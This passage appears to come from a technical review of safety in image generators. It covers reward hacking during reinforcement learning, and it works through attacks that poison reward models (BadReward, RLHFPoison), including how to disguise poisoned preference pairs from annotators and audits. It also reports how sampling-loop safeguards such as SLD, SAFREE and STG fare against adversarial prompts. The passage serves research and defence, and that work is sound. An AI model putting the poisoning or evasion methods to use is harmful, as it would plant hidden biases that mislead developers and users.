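| Penalty on every image | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.32 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.60 |

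GARDO learned almost as fast as training without a penalty and kept the original image quality and variety. It preserved quality less fully when the reward was GenEval, where the HPSv3 score fell to 9.27, compared with 6.73 without a penalty. On the text task, GARDO's HPSv3 score also fell to 9.51 after 1,400 steps, perhaps because a reference model that moves with the generator allows slow drift. GARDO also depends on auxiliary evaluators, so it would miss an exploit that raised their scores too.

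He and colleagues found a simpler source of trouble in the training formula. It usually converts each reward to

(reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If all the images in a group are about equally good, the standard deviation of their rewards is close to zero, and dividing by it turns meaningless differences into strong training signals. Removing the division raised the HPSv3 score from 8.11 to 8.32 but was not enough on its own.

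### How far the comparison with adversarial attacks goes

The comparison explains why reward hacking persists. Optimisation finds an evaluator's errors even when nobody intends it to, and it adjusts to any safeguard included in the score. Hiding the evaluator's gradient doesn't prevent this, since reinforcement learning exploited a text-reading program using only the program's scores. The comparison also suggests useful defences, such as RSA-FT.

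It is less helpful when the reward measures the wrong thing. An adversarial example usually looks unchanged to a person, whereas a black picture with no cat is an obvious failure. The darkness reward had no fragile adversarial gradient to remove, because it measured darkness accurately. Flattening would not help. If a reward is a weighted sum of pixel values, w · x, its lowest value within a distance ρ is

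w · x − ρ‖w‖

The second term is the same for every image, so the flattened reward has the same gradient as the original and still leads to a black picture. Fixing this requires a better reward or a limit on how far the images can change.

An attacker also chooses a target, so researchers can count how often the attack produces it. Nobody chose garbled text or bent rackets as targets, so there is no equivalent attack success rate, and a developer can't list every possible failure beforehand. Ban and colleagues wrote their detectors for exploits they had already observed. Unlike the victim of an attack, a developer controls the optimisation and can generate fewer candidates, strengthen the penalty or stop training early. That control is less useful if someone has deliberately corrupted the reward model, because the attacker can then choose which flaw it rewards.

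## How can an attacker corrupt the reward model itself?

A reward model learns from people's choices between images, so an attacker who supplies part of that data can choose a flaw for it to learn. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang (2024) manipulated preference rankings to plant a backdoor in a language model, which then gave longer answers whenever a question contained a trigger word. In *BADREWARD*, Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to image generators. Their attack, BadReward, can work without changing anyone's choices. The first version of the paper, posted in June 2025, tested it on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SD Turbo, and the latest revision uses Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. All four models are older than today's leading generators.

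### Where preference data enter

Duan and colleagues surveyed preference training in 14 image generators. Newer technical reports describe the same practice. *Wan-Image* (2026) describes adding preference data and reward models after supervised fine-tuning, and *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes building several reward models from separate sets of human annotations.

Duan and colleagues give two reasons why this stage suits an attacker. Preferences are subjective, so an odd choice doesn't look like a mistake. Preference training also tends to come late, so there may be no later stage to remove the effect. Qwen-Image-2.0 does have a later stage. *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes training a single student model to imitate the models produced by preference training. The student would probably imitate a planted preference too.

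### What a poisoned pair teaches

Each training example consists of a prompt p, the image x_w that a person chose and the image x_l that they rejected. The reward model r learns by minimising

−log σ(r(p, x_w) − r(p, x_l))

where σ turns the difference in scores into a probability, as before. The loss falls as the chosen image's lead grows.

Suppose the attacker wants blood to appear in pictures of traffic accidents. They contribute pairs with accident prompts in which the chosen image shows blood and the rejected one does not. A few such pairs can be enough, because they compete only with clean pairs on the same subject. Imagine 10,000 pairs, of which 200 are poisoned and only 20 of the clean ones involve an accident. If the clean votes split evenly on blood, the bloody image wins 210 of the 220 relevant comparisons. A reward model that fitted these votes exactly would score blood higher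 by log(210/10), or about 3. The poison makes up 2% of the dataset but 91% of the evidence about accidents. (A real reward model shares its weights across subjects, so the separation is less clean.)

In this version of the attack, anyone who looks at the pairs can see the blood. The attacker can hide it by exploiting the reward model's design. In the first version of the paper, the reward model consisted of CLIP's frozen encoders and a small trainable network h:

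r(p, x) = h(E(p), f(x))

Here E encodes the prompt and f encodes the image. Because h receives only the features, the attacker can alter a harmless image until its features nearly match those of a bloody one, as in the attacks on reference images.

An annotator who prefers this picture sees an ordinary street scene, but h learns to reward the features of a bloody one. When the generator later happens to produce an image that actually shows blood, the image has those features, so h gives it a high score.

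Disguising the images makes the attack less effective. Duan and colleagues made disguised images with three generators and tested the attack on one goal. Its success rate fell from 92% to 100% with undisguised images to between 73% and 83% with disguised ones, probably because the features matched only approximately. Their measurements of pixel error imply a typical change of about 10 to 15 brightness levels out of 255, although they describe the alterations as imperceptible. Changes of that size could be visible in a clear sky or on smooth skin, but an annotator comparing two pictures quickly might not notice them.

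### Controlling the votes or only the images

Duan and colleagues consider one attacker who has access to the annotation process and can alter the votes, and another who can only submit images for honest people to compare.

The attacker who controls votes has the easier job, since they can make any image win, including one that most people would reject. But a developer can detect a false vote by showing the same pair to more people, who will disagree with it. Robust training methods also target this kind of error. *TPO* (2026), for example, tests a defence for language models by swapping the chosen and rejected answers in 10% to 40% of the pairs.

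An attacker who only submits images has to make annotators want to choose the one that carries the concept. In the first version of the paper, the researchers deliberately generated the rejected images at lower quality to make that choice more likely. The annotators' votes are truthful, so asking more people would produce the same answer, and a method that looks for swapped labels has nothing to correct. The fault lies in what the encoder extracts from the winning image.

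Because this attack depends on human judgement, the revised paper includes a human study with 120 image pairs per condition. With that many pairs, a percentage near 50% has a margin of error of about nine points, so the study could detect a strong tendency but not a slight one.

Neither attacker knows the reward model, the generator or the training settings. To disguise the images, though, an attacker must make a good guess about the reward model's encoder. In the first version, the researchers matched features in CLIP, and the victim's reward model also used CLIP. CLIP is a reasonable guess for public reward models such as HPS and PickScore, which started from it, but less reasonable for one that started from a large vision-language model.

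The attack also assumes that the developer accepts outside images, for example by downloading a public preference dataset. A developer who collects votes only on images from generators it chose is harder to attack. For one comparison of reward models, Xu and colleagues used images from a pool of leading generators. An outsider would find it hard to add altered images without first compromising one of those generators, though a dishonest annotator could still vote falsely.

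### How GRPO amplifies a small bias

A poisoned reward model affects a generator's images only after a developer trains the generator with it. Many developers now use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a form of reinforcement learning that compares the rewards of a group of images generated from the same prompt. To calculate each image's *advantage*, GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from the image's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The advantage determines how strongly training makes that kind of image more or less likely.

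If four images have rewards of 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51, the mean is 0.5025 and the standard deviation is about 0.0043, so the last image's advantage is 0.0075 / 0.0043, or about 1.73. Raising the last reward to 0.70 changes the mean to 0.55 and the standard deviation to about 0.087, but the advantage is still about 1.73 because dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the size of the image's lead.

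The same thing happens in a group of any size if the images differ only in whether they contain the planted concept. When a share q of them contain it, their advantage is √((1 − q)/q) and that of the others is −√(q/(1 − q)), however small the reward for the concept. For a group of 16:

| Images with the concept | Advantage with it | Advantage without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
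| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 |

At first, training strongly reinforces the rare image that contains the concept. The generator then produces the concept more often, so later groups contain more examples to reinforce. Near the end, training penalizes the few images that still lack the concept.

Real images also differ in quality, and a large difference would outweigh a bias of 0.01. But *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models often give almost identical scores to similar images made for the same prompt. When the division magnifies such small gaps, a planted bias is worse than noise of the same size, because noise favours different images in different groups and partly averages out, while the bias favours the same concept every time.

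The division also weakens the usual penalty for diverging from the original model. In the simple case above, a raw gap of 0.01 between images with and without the concept becomes a gap of at least 2, so a penalty that would have offset the raw gap may now be far too weak.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping*, drop the division within each group and replace each reward's distance Δr from the mean with

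sign(Δr) · |Δr|^(1+γ)

A positive γ shrinks small gaps more than large ones. With γ = 1, a gap of 0.20 counts 400 times as much as a gap of 0.01, instead of 20 times. The method then rescales the results across the whole batch, so a prompt whose images all score alike has little influence. On FLUX.1-dev, this method raised the score on GenEval, the test for requested objects, to 0.67, while a standard form of GRPO lowered it to 0.54.

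Pref-GRPO compares images in pairs and uses each image's share of wins as its reward. This may help with random fluctuations, but it could make a planted bias worse. If one of four otherwise equal images contains blood and the comparison model slightly prefers blood, that image wins all three of its comparisons and gets the highest possible reward.

Neither method has a published test against poisoned preferences, and both would work poorly if the planted reward were large. It was large in the first version of *BADREWARD*, where reward models trained on disguised images scored the chosen image in the poisoned pairs above the rejected one by an average of 0.90 to 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1. Those experiments used older reinforcement learning methods. In the paper's formula, the advantage is the reward minus a baseline, with no division by the spread, and the attack still worked. An attacker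 who can plant a large bias may therefore not need GRPO's amplification, although that amplification makes small biases dangerous.

### Why DPO behaves differently

Diffusion-DPO trains the denoiser directly on the preference pairs. In simplified form, it minimises

−log σ(β · [gain on chosen image − gain on rejected image])

where "gain" means how much better the denoiser has become at predicting the noise added to an image, compared with the original model. The pairs are fixed before training starts. The generator doesn't draw new images for a reward model to score, so there is no loop in which a concept becomes more common and then gets reinforced again. The push from each pair also fades as the denoiser learns it, since the slope of the loss shrinks as the bracketed difference grows.

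DPO should also make the disguise less effective. The denoiser learns directly from the altered picture, which still looks like a harmless street scene, and DPO uses no CLIP-based reward model that could treat the picture as a bloody one. Pairs that show the concept openly could still teach it to the denoiser.

The closest measurements come from language models. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes DPO training of two models in which 10% of the pairs favoured answers with a negative stance towards AI. Both models learned to rank the attacker's answer higher on nearly all the poisoned pairs, but the attack success rate was 30% for one and 7% for the other, so a model can learn to rank an answer higher without often producing it.

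### How often the planted concept appeared

The revised experiments cover six attack goals on two generators, with 2% of the preference data poisoned. In the most successful case, the planted concept appeared in 96.88% of the images, but a goal involving anime-style cats failed on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

The likely reason is that reinforcement learning can only reward images that the generator actually draws. If a concept appears with probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once in a group of G images is

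1 − (1 − p)^G

With 16 images per group, the chance that at least one shows the concept is 81% when p is 10%, but only 1.6% when p is 0.1%. A generator that almost never draws an anime cat unprompted will therefore rarely produce one for the reward model to score. Without such an image, the group's advantages depend on unrelated differences, and the reward model's bias has no effect. The paper's first version already stated that the attack works only if the clean generator sometimes produces the concept by itself. DPO does not have this requirement, because the preference pairs supply the images.

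The first version reports the successes in more detail, on older models and with 3% poison. The table shows how often the planted feature appeared when the researchers made the poisoned images with Stable Diffusion 3.5. "New prompts" were fresh sentences about the same subject, written by GPT-4o.

| Planted feature | Generator | Clean model | Poisoned, training prompts | Poisoned, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
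| Glasses on old people | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 9% | 98% | 81% |
| Glasses on old people | SD Turbo | 11% | 92% | 85% |
| Blood at traffic accidents | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 7% | 84% | 59% |
| Blood at traffic accidents | SD Turbo | 3% | 88% | 75% |

The "Clean model" column gives the rates on the training prompts, and the rates on the new prompts were similar. Each figure comes from 100 prompts and has no error bars.

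Attacks with a third goal, changing the skin colour of women whom the prompt described as attractive, succeeded at similar rates. This kind of result is the hardest for a user to recognise as an attack, because each picture is plausible and only the proportions of skin colours across many pictures are wrong.

The attack also worked when a synonym replaced the original word in the prompt. The success rate fell by 7 to 22 percentage points but remained at least 3.8 times the clean model's. A developer or auditor who knows which subject to check could therefore find the bias even by testing only one wording.

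The attack's success depended heavily on the source of the poisoned images. With images from Stable Diffusion XL, blood appeared in only 17% of SD Turbo's pictures on the training prompts and 6% on new ones. More poison did not always help, as some runs with 1% did better than runs with 2% or 3%. An attacker who cannot test the attack on the victim's system would have trouble predicting the outcome.

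Some poisoned generators also produced unintended effects. One drifted into a comic-book style while learning to add glasses, and another put far too much blood in its images. These effects came from ordinary reward hacking, which exploited flaws in the reward model other than the one the attacker had planted, and they could reveal the attack.

### Filters and data audits

The first version of the paper proposed defences without testing them. The revision reports tests of output filters and data audits.

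Filtering the output with Q16, a classifier for inappropriate images, reduced the share of bloody images from 62.11% to 3.91%, but it rejected 75% of all images. If all three percentages refer to every image generated, Q16 also rejected about 44% of the images without blood, and about 16% of the images that passed still contained blood. Such a classifier may flag a traffic accident even when nobody is bleeding. A service that refuses three out of four requests for a legitimate subject is barely usable. Glasses or a change in skin colour are also no reason for a safety filter to reject an image.

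Auditing the preference data would address the cause, but the audits that Duan and colleagues tried caught at most 23.8% of the poisoned examples at a 5% false-positive rate. That is nearly five times as good as removing examples at random, but still of little practical use. In a set of 10,000 pairs with 200 poisoned ones, the best audit would catch about 48 poisoned pairs and discard 490 clean ones, reducing the poisoned share from 2% to 1.6%.

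Disguised poison is hard to find because only the mismatch between the picture and its features is unusual. The picture shows an ordinary scene, the vote is honest, and the features resemble those of a real photograph of something else. The original proposals included training a detector for such mismatches and comparing the reward with scores from an independent evaluator, such as a model that answers questions about the image. An evaluator trained on other data would not have the planted preference, but it might not lower an image's score for containing a pair of glasses, so the comparison could miss the attack.

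### Reward models in current generators

Duan and colleagues did not test a reward system like the one behind Qwen-Image-2.0-RL, which differs in several ways that could help or hurt an attacker. Xu and colleagues have annotators rate individual images from 1 to 5 instead of choosing between two. They fine-tune a vision-language model to predict the ratings, and use its average prediction as the reward:

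reward = Σ s · p(s), for s from 1 to 5

An attacker who submits images would need people to rate the altered image highly on its own, and could not rely on pairing it with a poor image.

The system also combines several reward models, for following the prompt, for beauty and for portraits. This sounds like protection against one corrupted member, but Xu and colleagues divide each model's rewards by their own spread before adding them up:

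advantage = Σₖ wₖ · (rewardₖ − meanₖ) / spreadₖ

If three models have equal weight and the poisoned one gives the four scores from the earlier example, it adds 1.73/3, or about 0.58, to the last image's advantage. If the system had averaged the raw scores first, a difference of 0.01 in one model's scores would probably have been negligible compared with the variation in the other two models' scores.

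Before training, Xu and colleagues discard prompts whose images all receive similar combined rewards. This removes many of the groups in which a tiny difference in scores could produce a full-sized training update. However, a prompt stays in if its images differ widely on another measure, such as how well they follow the text, even when the poisoned reward model scores them nearly equally. The filter also uses the reward models' scores, so a strongly planted preference could widen the range of combined rewards and help a prompt pass.

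The published experiments also leave out preference labels made by AI. *Fooling the LVLM Judges* (2025) found that vision-language models often gave inflated scores to generated images after simple manipulations, such as changing the brightness or drawing a box around an object. If a developer uses such a model in place of human annotators, an attacker could try to submit images that the model would choose even if people wouldn't, and the reward model would then learn from those labels.

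## How do safeguards inside the sampling loop work?

A safeguard inside the sampling loop can change the picture while it forms, so the user still gets an image. Filters that check the prompt before sampling or the finished image afterward usually block the request instead. The safeguards in this section do not change the denoiser's weights, so a provider can add them to an existing generator. Each needs some description of what to avoid, which can be text, a detector or a set of example images.

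### Steering away from an unsafe text

*Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022) introduced a method, SLD for short, that extends classifier-free guidance with a second text. At each step the denoiser makes one prediction for the prompt, one for a blank and one for a list of unsafe keywords. The standard list has 20 keywords from seven categories, such as hate, violence and sexual content. The program combines the predictions as

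ε̃ = ε(blank) + ω · [ε(prompt) − ε(blank)] − μ · [ε(unsafe) − ε(blank)]

The ω term pulls the image towards the prompt, and the μ term pushes it away from the unsafe text. If μ equals ω, the formula reduces to an ordinary "negative prompt", in which the unsafe text replaces the blank prompt.

SLD varies μ during sampling. *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* (2024) explains that the push is active only when the predictions for the prompt and the unsafe text are aligned, which leaves most harmless requests unaffected. In *Training-Free Safe Denoisers for Safe Use of Diffusion Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) object that SLD's push grows with the distance between the two predictions, even though a small distance signals danger.

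SLD works much better on plainly harmful prompts than on adversarial ones. Xiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Collides*, tested its strongest setting on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures. The share of harmful images fell from 42.2% to 12.7%. *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) tested SLD on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with MMA-Diffusion, a set of adversarial prompts for nudity, and the attack success rate fell only from 96.2% to 88.1%. (Both are older models, and the two teams may have used different SLD settings.)

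### Filtering the prompt's embeddings

SAFREE changes the prompt's embeddings instead of the noise prediction. Yoon, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *SAFREE*, encode a list of unsafe phrases and treat the resulting vectors as the columns of a matrix C. These vectors span an unsafe subspace, and the matrix

P = C(CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀ

projects any vector onto it. To find the words responsible for unsafe content, SAFREE leaves out each word i in turn, averages the embeddings of the remaining words, and measures how far this average p̄₋ᵢ lies from the subspace:

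dᵢ = ‖(I − P) p̄₋ᵢ‖

If removing a word moves the rest of the prompt away from the subspace, that word probably carried the unsafe meaning. SAFREE flags the word when dᵢ, the distance from the subspace after removing it, is more than 1% above the average of the other distances.

Deleting a flagged word could make the sentence incoherent, so SAFREE replaces its embedding p with

p′ = Q(I − P)p

The factor (I − P) removes the part in the unsafe subspace. Q then projects the result onto the space spanned by the averages p̄₋ᵢ to keep it close to the original prompt. This projection may restore some of what (I − P) removed.

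SAFREE uses the filtered embeddings for only part of the sampling loop. The number of steps is 10 · sigmoid(1 − cos(p, p′)), rounded, where p and p′ are the prompt embeddings before and after filtering and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). This gives five steps when the filter barely changes the prompt and at most nine when it changes the prompt completely. SAFREE also weakens image features linked to the flagged words.

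Yoon and colleagues report that SAFREE produced 22% less unsafe content than other training-free methods across five sets of prompts. An unreadable adversarial prompt still has to pass through the text encoder, so a filter on embeddings can catch some prompts that a list of banned words would miss. However, *Decoupled Safety Control* found that SAFREE still let through 60.1% of attacks that used the MMA-Diffusion prompts.

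SAFREE calculates its correction from the text before any image exists, so it cannot respond to unsafe content that comes from another source, such as the altered reference images that bypassed it in the IP-Adapter tests.

### Guidance by a safety function

A safety function g scores the picture itself. Na and colleagues derive guidance from such a score by adding the condition "safe" to the identity behind classifier guidance:

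∇ log p(xₜ | c, safe) = ∇ log p(xₜ | c) + ∇ log p(safe | xₜ, c)

Here c is the text embedding, and the gradients are with respect to the noisy image xₜ. The denoiser supplies the first term on the right. The second term requires the probability that xₜ will turn into a safe picture, which is

p(safe | xₜ, c) = average of p(safe | x₀) over the clean images x₀ that could have produced xₜ

This equation assumes that the finished image alone determines whether it is safe. The assumption would fail under a rule that allows a picture for one request and forbids it for another. Even when the assumption holds, nobody can calculate the average exactly, so Na and colleagues make three approximations.

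Safeguards inside the sampling loop replace the probability p(safe | x₀) with the detector's score g(x₀). The score has to be proportional to the probability, and ranking images correctly isn't enough. In a two-dimensional example, the unguided samples centre on (1, 0), and the safest point is (1, 2). If d is the distance to the safest point, the correct safety function is exp(−d²/2). The function exp(−d⁴/2) ranks every point in the same order, but its log has a slope of size 2d³ instead of d. At the centre of the unguided samples, where d is 2, the push towards the safest point is therefore 16 instead of 2.

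They also use the shortcut from training-free guidance and score the denoised estimate x̂₀ instead of each possible image. If g is Lipschitz with constant L, the error in the score is at most

L × (average distance of the possible images from x̂₀)

The error is largest early in the loop, when a detector might fail to flag a blurred average even if half of the images in it are unsafe. The limit applies only to the score, not to the gradient that guidance follows.

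The last approximation uses the denoiser's prediction to calculate x̂₀, and a real denoiser's errors are likely to be worse for unusual images.

### Moving the image or moving the text

The derivation leads directly to Safe Data Guidance (SDG), which adds ∇ log g(x̂₀) to the score and so pushes the noisy image. Na and colleagues prefer Safe Text embedding Guidance (STG), which pushes the text embedding:

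c ← c + ρ · ∇_c g(x̂₀)

At each chosen step, the program predicts the finished picture, scores it with the detector, and traces the gradient back through the detector and the denoiser to the embedding. It then changes the embedding and continues sampling with the new one. It skips the change if the picture's unsafe score is below a threshold, so most ordinary requests should be unaffected.

Changing the text also changes the score that the denoiser computes for the image. For small ρ,

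∇ log p(xₜ | c + ρ∇_c g) ≈ ∇ log p(xₜ | c) + ρ · ∇[∇_c g · ∇_c log p(xₜ | c)]

The product in brackets is large when the text change that improves safety also makes the current image more probable. STG therefore steers towards images that are plausible under the denoiser for a safer text, whereas SDG follows the detector even if the resulting images are implausible. The formula omits terms in ρ², so this argument weakens as the guidance gets stronger.

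In the two-dimensional example, the wrongly shaped safety function biased SDG's samples but affected STG much less. Similarly, in tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with nudity guidance switched on for ordinary captions, SDG raised the FID from 23.22 to 26.90, while STG lowered it to 22.00. Each FID is based on only 3,000 images, so STG's apparent improvement over the unguided model may be noise. STG also lowered the CLIP score slightly, from 31.96 to 31.14, because it changes the text that the image has to match.

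### How well the safety function worked

For nudity, the safety function was the negative of NudeNet's total confidence score for exposed body parts. The next table comes from the team's timing test on adversarial prompts. "Similarity" compares each picture with the one the generator would have made without the safeguard, where 1 means no visible change.

| Safeguard | Judged safe | Similarity | Seconds for four images | Memory |
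|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | – | 15.8 | 8.2 GB |
| SLD | 76% | 0.65 | 22.7 | 13.5 GB |
| SAFREE | 36% | 0.73 | 23.2 | 13.6 GB |
| STG, lightest setting | 79% | 0.90 | 23.9 | 45.4 GB |
| STG, heaviest setting | 92% | 0.84 | 50.8 | 45.4 GB |

At its lightest setting, STG was about as safe as SLD and changed the pictures much less. SAFREE did worse than SLD here but better in all three adversarial tests in *Decoupled Safety Control*, so the ranking of the two depends on the prompts and settings. Na and colleagues say they used a harder version of one prompt set, Ring-A-Bell, than the SAFREE team did.

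STG uses extra memory because it has to store the denoiser's intermediate results to compute the gradient. The 45.4 GB it needs is more than most consumer graphics cards have. Running the model at half precision cut this to 22.8 GB and the lightest setting's time to 14.0 seconds. Generation without a safeguard took longer, but the team timed it and the other methods only at full precision.

For violence, the safety function was the negative CLIP score between the picture and a short text about violence. GPT-4o judged the results. The table shows the strongest published setting on several generators, all older than FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image-2.1. LCM is a fast generator that needs only four steps.

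| Generator | Judged safe without STG | Judged safe with STG | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 | 11% | 70% | 0.60 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 12% | 68% | 0.57 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 4% | 77% | 0.80 |
| PixArt-α | 8% | 76% | 0.56 |
| LCM | 2% | 80% | 0.48 |

STG works with generators that use T5 as well as those that use only CLIP, but between a fifth and a third of the pictures were still unsafe. On most of these generators, the safer pictures often differed considerably from the originals.

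However, *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* (2026) reports that methods like STG typically fail in fast generators if they act only in their usual part of the loop, because too few steps remain. In its tests on another four-step generator, the guidance had a negligible effect unless it was applied throughout the loop.

To remove an artist's style, Na and colleagues used the CLIP score for the word "art" minus the score for the artist's name. GPT-4o then chose which of five artists had most likely made each picture. For prompts that named Van Gogh, it chose him 100% of the time without a safeguard, 60% with SLD, 45% with SAFREE and 30% with STG. For the contemporary artist Kelly McKernan, STG reduced the rate from 90% to 10%. Random guessing would give 20%, so little recognisable style remained, but each rate comes from only 20 prompts. The side effects were small, as GPT-4o's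 accuracy on the other artists fell by four to six percentage points.

STG can also change the mix of people in a set of pictures. Without it, none of 250 pictures of a nurse showed a man. A safety function that penalised any difference between the CLIP scores for "male nurse" and "female nurse" raised the share of pictures showing a man to 47%, although image quality fell at high strength. This function scores each picture on how equally it matches the two descriptions and does not measure the balance of the whole set.

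The adversarial prompts in these tests came from existing attacks on other systems. One test used a stronger attack, which learned a special token to get past a generator fine-tuned for safety. Adding STG to that generator helped more than adding SLD or SAFREE. None of these attacks was optimised against STG's own safety function.

### Steering by an external harm density

Carvajal Reyes, Fontbona and Tobar (2025), in *Towards SFW sampling for diffusion models via external conditioning*, steer the denoised estimate directly. They assume a density p_h that is high for harmful pictures and replace x̂₀ with

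x̂₀ − γ · ∇ log p_h(x̂₀) if p_h(x̂₀) ≥ η, and leave it unchanged otherwise

The gradient is with respect to x̂₀, so unlike in STG, it does not have to pass back through the denoiser. This should save memory, although the gradient still passes through the decoder.

Their density is the cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of the picture and a forbidden concept. A provider can therefore add a concept by typing its name, and an outside body such as a regulator could supply its own classifier. But a cosine similarity is not really a probability, and the density can be unreliable for pictures unlike any that CLIP learned from. The threshold η is meant to prevent corrections based on such noise, but it only partly succeeds, because an unreliable density can also be too high.

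In tests on Stable Diffusion with separate detectors, the method reduced explicit content about as well as some fine-tuning methods, with little loss of quality. The theoretical guarantee that corrected images stay close to natural ones requires a perfect autoencoder (the network that compresses and restores images), which no real system has.

### Steering by examples of unsafe images

The Safe Denoiser, Kim and colleagues' method, describes harm with a set of unsafe pictures. Its formula follows from simple averaging. Let w be the probability that the current noisy image came from an unsafe picture. The ordinary denoised estimate D is then a mixture of the average unsafe picture U and the average safe picture S:

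D = wU + (1 − w)S

Solving for S gives

S = D + [w / (1 − w)] · (D − U)

The correction has a weight of 0.25 when w is 0.2 and a weight of 1 when w is 0.5. With the exact values of w, D and U, the sampler would produce only safe pictures.

The program has to estimate U and the weight. For U, it averages the example pictures, emphasizing those that could more easily have produced the current noisy image. Calculating the exact weight would require comparing that image with every safe picture in the training data, and there may be billions of them. Kim and colleagues instead use a constant times the average likelihood of the unsafe examples. If the constant is too small, the sampler still produces unsafe pictures, and if it is too large, the sampler also avoids safe pictures that resemble the unsafe ones.

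The correction works only early in the loop. Later, as the noise fades, nearly all the weight goes to the closest example, and subtracting that picture damages fine details. The examples must also cover the kinds of harm users might request. In *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models*, Yusuf, Jiang and Park (2026) adapt the method to text and note that it assumes only a small share of the data is unsafe. They recommend retraining the model if the share is larger.

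On MMA-Diffusion's prompts, the Safe Denoiser reduced the attack success rate on Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 96.2% to 63.3%. SAFREE alone reduced it to 60.1%, and the two together reduced it to 46.9%. The combination helps because the methods use different information, but the remaining failures reflect the gap between the Safe Denoiser's implementation and its exact formula.

### Deciding when and how strongly to intervene

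*Decoupled Safety Control* (DSC), published in October 2026, adds a controller to an existing safeguard. SLD uses the same unsafe text to define the harm, detect it, set the direction of the correction and determine how long the correction lasts. This can cause problems when harmful and harmless content overlap. In an underwear advertisement, for example, a strong correction may ruin the picture and a weak one may leave nudity.

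At each step, DSC considers a direct correction and a gentler one that protects the rest of the prompt. For each, it calculates

unsafe pressure = ½ · [1 + cos(correction, unsafe evidence)]

overlap = max(0, cos(correction, direction to preserve))

With SLD, the unsafe evidence is the difference between the predictions for the prompt and the unsafe text. The direction to preserve is the difference between the predictions for the prompt and a blank prompt. DSC rejects corrections with too much overlap or too little compatibility with the prompt. From the rest, it chooses the one with the highest unsafe pressure. If none remains, only the original safeguard is applied.

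The next table shows attack success rates on Stable Diffusion 1.4 for three sets of adversarial nudity prompts, and FID for ordinary captions. Safety-Guided Flow (SGF) extends the Safe Denoiser.

| Safeguard | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiff | MMA-Diffusion | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.7% | 80.9% | 96.2% | 25.04 |
| SLD | 48.1% | 62.9% | 88.1% | 36.47 |
| SLD with SGF | 22.8% | 35.3% | 29.7% | 36.83 |
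| SLD with DSC | 8.9% | 6.0% | 16.9% | 32.68 |
| SAFREE | 27.8% | 35.3% | 60.1% | 25.29 |
| SAFREE with SGF | 5.1% | 16.4% | 42.3% | 23.73 |
| SAFREE with DSC | 2.5% | 13.7% | 16.7% | 20.95 |

DSC has a clear advantage over SGF on MMA-Diffusion. On Ring-A-Bell, which has only 79 prompts here, the two SAFREE combinations differ by two images. On Stable Diffusion 3, adding DSC to SAFREE cut the attack success rate on Ring-A-Bell from 27.8% to 3.8%.

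DSC took 0.158 seconds longer per image than SAFREE, which took 4.938 seconds. Replacing any one of DSC's five stages with SAFREE's default behaviour raised the MMA-Diffusion rate from 16.7% to between 39.4% and 49.2%, so no single stage accounts for the improvement.

Combining SAFREE with DSC improved FID on ordinary captions compared with using no safeguard, but lowered the CLIP score from 31.38 to 30.36, so the combination must be changing harmless pictures too. The tests used existing prompt sets, so they don't show how DSC would perform against prompts optimised to defeat it.

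### When corrections for different harms conflict

Xiang and colleagues found that adding more kinds of harm to SLD's list can weaken the safeguard, because the corrections for different harms may point in conflicting directions. This can be a problem for providers, who usually want to block several kinds of harm at once.

Suppose the correction for sexual content is (1, 0) and the correction for hate is (−0.8, 0.6). Both have length 1. Their average is (0.1, 0.3), which keeps only 10% of the push away from sexual content and 10% of the push away from hate, since 0.1 × (−0.8) + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.1. Multiplying the average by ten gives (1, 3). This restores the full push away from sexual content but adds a push three times as large at right angles to it, which could spoil the picture.

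SLD joins all the keywords into one text, and the denoiser makes a single prediction for that text instead of averaging separate corrections. To check whether the result still behaves like an average, Xiang and colleagues measured how closely the combined direction aligned with each category's own direction. On sexual prompts, the direction for sexual content was notably weak in the combination, and the pattern changed from step to step.

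They then tested SLD with different lists on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using 500 sexual and 500 violent prompts. The table shows the share of harmful images.

| Categories on SLD's list | Sexual prompts | Violent prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | 52.8% |
| Sexual content | 3.2% | 26.4% |
| Violence | 59.4% | 6.2% |
| Hate | 72.4% | 34.6% |
| Hate and sexual content | 5.8% | 20.4% |
| All seven | 48.8% | 13.6% |

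The rise from 3.2% to 48.8% is far too large to be chance. A provider who tested SLD with only the sexual keywords and then deployed the full list would badly overestimate its protection. However, on violent prompts, combining the hate and sexual categories worked better than using either alone.

There is less evidence that using the wrong category can be worse than using no safeguard. The rise from 67.2% to 72.4% is about the size of the margin of error. According to the supplement to *When Safety Collides*, there was a similar rise with SAFREE, but it almost disappeared with a more detailed list of keywords, and on Stable Diffusion 3 the rate fell slightly. Combining all seven categories still weakened the safeguard on Stable Diffusion 3, where the harmful rate on sexual prompts was 7.8% with the right category and 18.2% with all seven.

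The proposed remedy, Conflict-aware Adaptive Safety Guidance (CASG), corrects for one category at a time. At every step, it calculates a direction for each category i and one for the prompt:

gᵢ = ε(category i) − ε(blank)

g_prompt = ε(prompt) − ε(blank)

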